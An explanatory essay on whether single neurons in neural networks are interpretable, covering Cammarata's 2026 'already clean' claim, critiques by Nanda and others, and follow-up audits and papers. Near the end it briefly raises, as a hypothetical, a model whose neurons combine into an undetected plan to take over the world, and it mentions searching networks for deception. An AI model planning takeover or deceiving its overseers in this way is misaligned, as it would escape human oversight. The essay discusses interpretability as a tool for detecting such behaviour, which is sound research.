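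Researchers also can't use an autoencoder to determine how many features a layer represents, because they choose the number of directions themselves. Larger autoencoders tend to split what smaller ones represent as a single feature. One of Bricken's larger autoencoders had more than a hundred directions that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. All of these directions may be useful to the model, but counting each one as a separate feature would make almost any layer appear to have more features than neurons.

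## Was the single neuron given up too early?

By 2023, many researchers had stopped trying to understand networks neuron by neuron and were training sparse autoencoders instead. Units such as 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, had convinced them that neurons mix unrelated things, and superposition gave them a reason to expect such mixing everywhere. Nick Cammarata had helped persuade them. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, sorted the curve unit's photographs by hand, and started OpenAI's project to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, took back much of the case against single neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

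He claims that most neurons in modern models have one main job, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons that seemed to have several. Either claim could be true without the other, since most neurons might be readable in a network that still uses some superposition. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, but an OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

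### The cat and car unit again

Cammarata had seen the preferred images of unit 4e:55 hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might all show. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says it was then obvious that the unit responds to a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both narrow to a point. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the unit responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times reports that a dobermann's face doesn't activate it. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units like this, each for a pose that dogs, cars and other objects can share. When a neuron puzzles him, he tries to describe it without naming any group of objects.

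The V shape explains more than the old description, "cats and cars", which gave no reason to expect the unit to respond to pool tables or bullet trains. But it doesn't explain everything Olah and colleagues had described. Their synthetic images had whiskers, eyes, furry legs and shiny metal, and fur would not activate a unit that responded only to shape. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata clarified in a revision of 30 October that the unit still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common. This account fits the evidence better than "a V-shape neuron", but it is less simple.

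The methods from the curve study could measure how much of the response is due to the shape. A program could draw V's at different angles, round off their points, and fill the same outline with fur, metal or nothing. Whatever the result, 4e:55 alone still doesn't give a later layer enough information to determine whether the image contains a cat or a car, so that part of the original problem remains.

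Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that first introduced superposition in *Zoom In*. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of units for dogs. The team thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later units could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination. If he is right, the example fails, because storing a feature is useless if nothing retrieves it. He also knows of no other published circuit with this structure. However, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues still show that superposition can happen.

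### Growth instead of packing

Cammarata's alternative is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts to detect things during training that resemble what it already detects, and then things that resemble those. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which has the same meaning as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" among its preferred inputs and might well call it polysemantic.

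The idea comes from a little-noticed subsection of the 2021 study of CLIP. CLIP's unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip seems to be an example, since it could have responded to one of them first and then come to respond to the others because they are spelled similarly.

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which other subjects a neuron responds to besides its main one. Under superposition, the best subjects to combine are those that rarely occur together, however little they have in common, whereas under recursive generalization each subject should resemble at least one of the others. Resemblance is a weak test because a long enough chain of resemblances can connect almost any two subjects, much as a "Famous Jedi" cell can explain any response to Luke Skywalker and Yoda. A neuron's training history is a stricter test, because researchers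 can check saved copies of the model to see whether the neuron responded to "diy" before "do it yourself".

Cammarata reports that this pattern holds everywhere he has watched neurons develop. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, followed the units he found hardest to interpret, and found that they were spreading into "reasonable, adjacent territory". This is a harder test than following typical units. But Cammarata himself decided what counted as adjacent, and a second person might have judged differently.

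Some apparent mixtures have a simpler cause. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The model had apparently learned to read Base64, and a person looking at the raw text would not have seen the connection.

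Cammarata's strongest evidence against superposition comes from modifying InceptionV1. When the OpenAI team first studied the model, almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes this to the old design, which overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools, which made those layers look worse. He applied architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the resulting network, he counts 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units as easily interpretable.

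He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Units in the smaller ones covered broader subjects, whereas the toy networks suggest they should have held more unrelated things. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, where a large one has a separate unit for each. A defender of superposition could reply that this is still packing, since different kinds of car share a unit and rarely appear in the same photograph. But cars and dogs rarely appear together either, so that doesn't explain why a car would share a unit with another car rather than with a dog.

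This is good evidence about image classifiers, with two reservations. First, the last layer of InceptionV1 has 1,024 units for 1,000 classes, so at its normal size the network has about one unit per class. A language model has to deal with far more than 1,000 subjects. Second, the result seems at odds with the human tests of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which newer image models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The two results don't strictly conflict, because those models differed from InceptionV1 in size and training data as well as design. Running the same test on the altered network with volunteers would show whether other people find it as easy to interpret as Cammarata does.

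### Gated neurons and their two poles

Cammarata's figures for language models count poles rather than neurons, because of how neurons in most recent models work. Instead of one set of input weights, each neuron has two. For a residual stream x, it computes a gate sum g · x and an "up" sum u · x, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Engineers call the combination SwiGLU. Four invented cases show what it does:

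| Gate sum | SiLU of gate sum | Up sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a strong activation usually needs a positive gate sum. The activation then has the same sign as the up sum.

The two signs are therefore different events. The inputs that make the up sum strongly positive may have nothing in common with those that make it strongly negative, and the neuron has opposite effects on the stream in the two cases. Choi and colleagues had already described the two sides separately for a neuron that responds to "Eastern" on one side and to Portland on the other. Combining the two lists of passages would produce a mixture, even though each list may be clear on its own.

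Counting poles instead of neurons makes the results look somewhat cleaner, though. A neuron with a different function at each pole has two functions, but counting poles scores it as two successes. If 90 per cent of poles have one function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one function at each pole. Some neurons use only one pole, which complicates converting from poles to neurons.

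### What the audits counted

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The figures depend heavily on how far down a neuron's range of activations one looks. A neuron that responds most strongly to the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period, so including weaker activations adds related subjects. The method of choosing a cut-off also matters. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens out of a million, with a maximum activation of 20, and exceeds 10 on only ten of them. Taking the top 0.1 per cent of tokens includes all 1,000, whereas a cut-off at half the maximum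 leaves ten, so the first method will find more related subjects. Cammarata opposes imposing one rule on every neuron and thinks researchers should trust the range that the neuron has learned.

Not all of these judgement calls favour Cammarata. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata puts the share of poles without arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent in samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations. He notes that these samples were small, and that he had removed the overall score from the essay but restored it when early readers asked for a rough number.

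People soon compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, as Cammarata does in the essay. As thezvi points out, the two figures measure different things. The older figure counts neurons whose descriptions scored above 0.7, and the newer one counts poles that seem to have one main function. A neuron whose description scores 0.4 falls below the 2023 threshold but may still have one main function.

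Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL, which allows a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons now appear to have just one main meaning, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. Since the model is the same, the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a more lenient question, in unknown proportions, rather than from cleaner neurons. Scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons by the 2023 method would separate the two effects.

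### Can the descriptions predict activations?

Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites an *MIT Technology Review* article of 19 October. Three weeks later, Goodfire released the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, which addresses at least the criticism that the claims were untested.

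They name three findings that would have counted against studying single neurons. Neurons might rarely have an identifiable role in the computation. They might respond strongly to such varied inputs that no short description covers them. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly. The team looked for each of these in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts, and the model routes each token to a few of them.

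To find a neuron's role, the team traced which earlier neurons drove it on a given input and which later neurons used its output. They called these connected neurons a subcircuit and grouped similar subcircuits into modes, each representing one way the network uses the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues had split units in image classifiers in a similar way, but using only the earlier units. Adding the later ones is a clear improvement, because two inputs can reach a neuron by different routes and still have the same effect on the rest of the network.

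Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. One neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for "tornado", which ends in the same three letters. Tigges and colleagues are more cautious than the essay. They say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and claim only that a short description can cover the few functions of a neuron's important activations.

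AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on the neurons, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. But the alternatives were random passages, which makes the test fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "US states" would score about as well as "Colorado". Using passages about Utah as alternatives would be a better test. Scores for neuron descriptions have had this weakness since 2023.

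The simulation test is harder. The team removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a simulator model had produced, token by token, from the neuron's description. The simulations undid 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible simulation could have undone. If removing a neuron raises the model's error from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible simulation brings it back to 2.02, then the recoverable damage is 0.08 and a score of 73 per cent means the error falls to about 2.04. Unlike a correlation, this score weights each mistake in the simulation by how much it affects the model's predictions. The test covers only the neuron's stronger activations.

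The agents could also use a description of the neuron to write text that activated it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This comes close to feature visualization, which had lacked a good counterpart in language models. It shows that the description includes something that drives the neuron, but it doesn't rule out other things that drive it too. Geirhos and colleagues made a similar point about images, that an input at the extreme of a unit's range guarantees little about the rest of the range.

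### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the token "John" to the residual stream, although its inputs look as mixed as those of a neuron that responds to citations and Korean text.

In work for Anthropic published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap use this neuron to argue that researchers had been looking at what activates a neuron when they should have looked at what it outputs. The automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and reading that vector with the wrong sign would also have misled researchers.

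They interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer. If a vector means the same thing throughout the network, adding it a few layers earlier or later should have much the same effect, and they found that it roughly does across most layers. This answers the objection that each layer seemed to have its own code, which had made neurons look hopeless for tracing a computation.

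Their main result is that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is informative because a neuron's output vector never changes, so if the vector stood for both Korean text and web requests, the neuron would add both whenever it was strongly active, even when only one was relevant.

The result doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons have a single meaning, since it counts cases and concerns only the output. The John neuron also passes only by a lenient standard, because the two Johns have no more in common than a bank that lends money and the bank of a river. Ait Hou and Hwa would say that the neuron tracks a word rather than a meaning. That is presumably what is needed in one of the model's last layers, just before it outputs the next token. In earlier layers, a neuron's output mostly feeds into other neurons, and there may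 be no word for what it adds.

### Do larger models have cleaner neurons?

Cammarata expects neurons to become narrower and easier to recognise as models grow. Dravid and colleagues found that whether this happens depends on the neurons examined. They call neurons that match across separately trained models "Rosetta neurons". Besides image models, they compared four families of language models, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text.

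As the models grew from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of Rosetta neurons increased, but they made up a smaller share of the total, as in the image models. Untrained networks had hardly any matches and showed no such trend, so the method alone doesn't produce it.

The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons, a growing majority, remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect. In larger models, more of the shared neurons specialised in areas such as code and mathematics. The researchers used some of these neurons to pick out text from one area of code, then trained a model further on that text. The resulting model matched one trained on text known to come from that area, which is a good practical sign that these neurons are selective.

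They explain the pattern by competition between features for neurons. In their model, the feature ranked r has importance r^−β, with β greater than 1. With β = 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. A bigger network can give separate neurons to more of the important features, but it also represents more minor features, which have to share neurons. Each network mixes the minor features differently, so the shared neurons have no match in other networks.

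This seems to contradict Cammarata, since most neurons in a large model would then be mixtures. But the explanation depends on the assumption that the network has more features than neurons, so its fit to the data isn't independent evidence of superposition. A neuron can also be clear without having a match. If one model has a single neuron for cars and another has three for different kinds of car, at least two of the three will go unmatched. Cammarata's account doesn't obviously explain why the unmatched neurons should be less selective, unless many of them are simply broader.

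### What counts as one concept?

Nanda's main complaint is that the essay sets too loose a standard for saying a neuron has one meaning. Several of the essay's own examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. His objection is understandable, because responding to both "Do it yourself" and the letters "iy" looks like one job only to someone who has followed how the neuron developed.

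Cammarata replies in the essay that the count matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he suggests counting two or three meanings in the same neuron as a group, because the network treats them as similar. He also calls polysemanticity more a claim about the observer than about the neuron, since the term often means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet.

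The reply is reasonable about 4e:55, where someone did eventually find one, but it can become circular. If sharing a neuron is the only evidence that the network treats two things as similar, no neuron could ever count as an arbitrary mixture, so the reply needs independent evidence. Tigges and colleagues provide the right kind, because they ask first how later neurons use a neuron's output and only second whether its inputs resemble each other. Bowers proposed a similar test for brain cells, in which a cell stands for one thing if the rest of the system uses it as a sign of that thing. By that test, "iy" and "do it yourself" would belong together if the same later neurons responded to both in the same way, but not if other neurons had to separate them first.

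Nanda seems to be right on the narrower question of wording. "One main job, often with small related offshoots" is a weaker claim than what most people understand by "one meaning", and much of the excitement was about the stronger claim.

### Do weak activations matter?

A neuron's strongest activations may have a clear subject while its weaker ones don't. If the network uses the weaker activations, a description of the strongest ones leaves out part of what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues argue that the network mostly doesn't use them. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent when they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations, and they found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd.

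An increase of 2.9 per cent is small but not trivial. For a model with an average error of 2.0, it adds 0.058, which lowers the probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 6 per cent on average. The cut-offs are also less extreme than they sound. The top 3 per cent of 10 billion tokens is 300 million tokens, far more than the handful of passages people usually base a description on. In image models, Zimmermann and colleagues found that when people had only the top photographs to go on, their accuracy fell sharply as early as the 99th percentile.

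inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the figures came from a single model and repeated the test on 23 open models. In the original test, each token kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in its chosen experts, or about 7.8 per cent, and one expert that is always active stayed untouched. inneratom-ai allowed each of the 23 models the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measured how many neurons it had to keep.

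In Gemma 3, a family of models without experts, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Cammarata would hope for a fall like this, but 21.5 per cent is still well above 7.8 per cent. The two kinds of model aren't easy to compare, because choosing experts already excludes most of the neurons in a mixture-of-experts model. The number of neurons needed for each token also rose about twentyfold, because the largest Gemma has some 35 times as many neurons as the smallest. A larger model may therefore have clearer neurons but still leave a researcher with many more to follow at every step.

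### Do combinations carry what single neurons don't?

Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that even correct descriptions of every neuron in a model could be incomplete in ways that matter. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately silly, but similar cases are hard to rule out from descriptions of single neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

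There are real, harmless examples of models carrying information about something for which they have no unit. CLIP has no unit for jealousy and represents it partly as success plus grumpiness. Nobody could tell from correct labels for those two units that the model can recognise jealousy. InceptionV1 carries information about some curve orientations for which it has no unit.

Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates. Each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so he thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to search it for one vague concept such as deception. Shone and Dunlap offer some support, having found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. A combination of relevant parts is much easier to notice than one of unrelated parts, such as spikes and socks. But one would expect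 the parts to be related when a model recalls a fact, and the finding doesn't show that plans or intentions work the same way.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the most advanced models, according to *Media Monitor*. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because a researcher could know the main job of 90 per cent of a model's poles and still not know how they work together to produce an answer. In the grammar circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama, for example, the connections between neurons were a much bigger obstacle than the neurons themselves.

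Unfamiliar inputs make this harder. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to both Goodfire publications that researchers wanted to understand language models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. The descriptions come from ordinary text, where each neuron is active alongside the neurons that usually accompany it. A strange prompt could activate familiar neurons in a combination that never occurred in those 10 billion tokens, and each description might then be accurate while the model did something that none of them suggested. The last step of Cammarata's argument is that studying a network's own neurons and circuits might be most of what interpretability needs, and he himself labels this step highly speculative.
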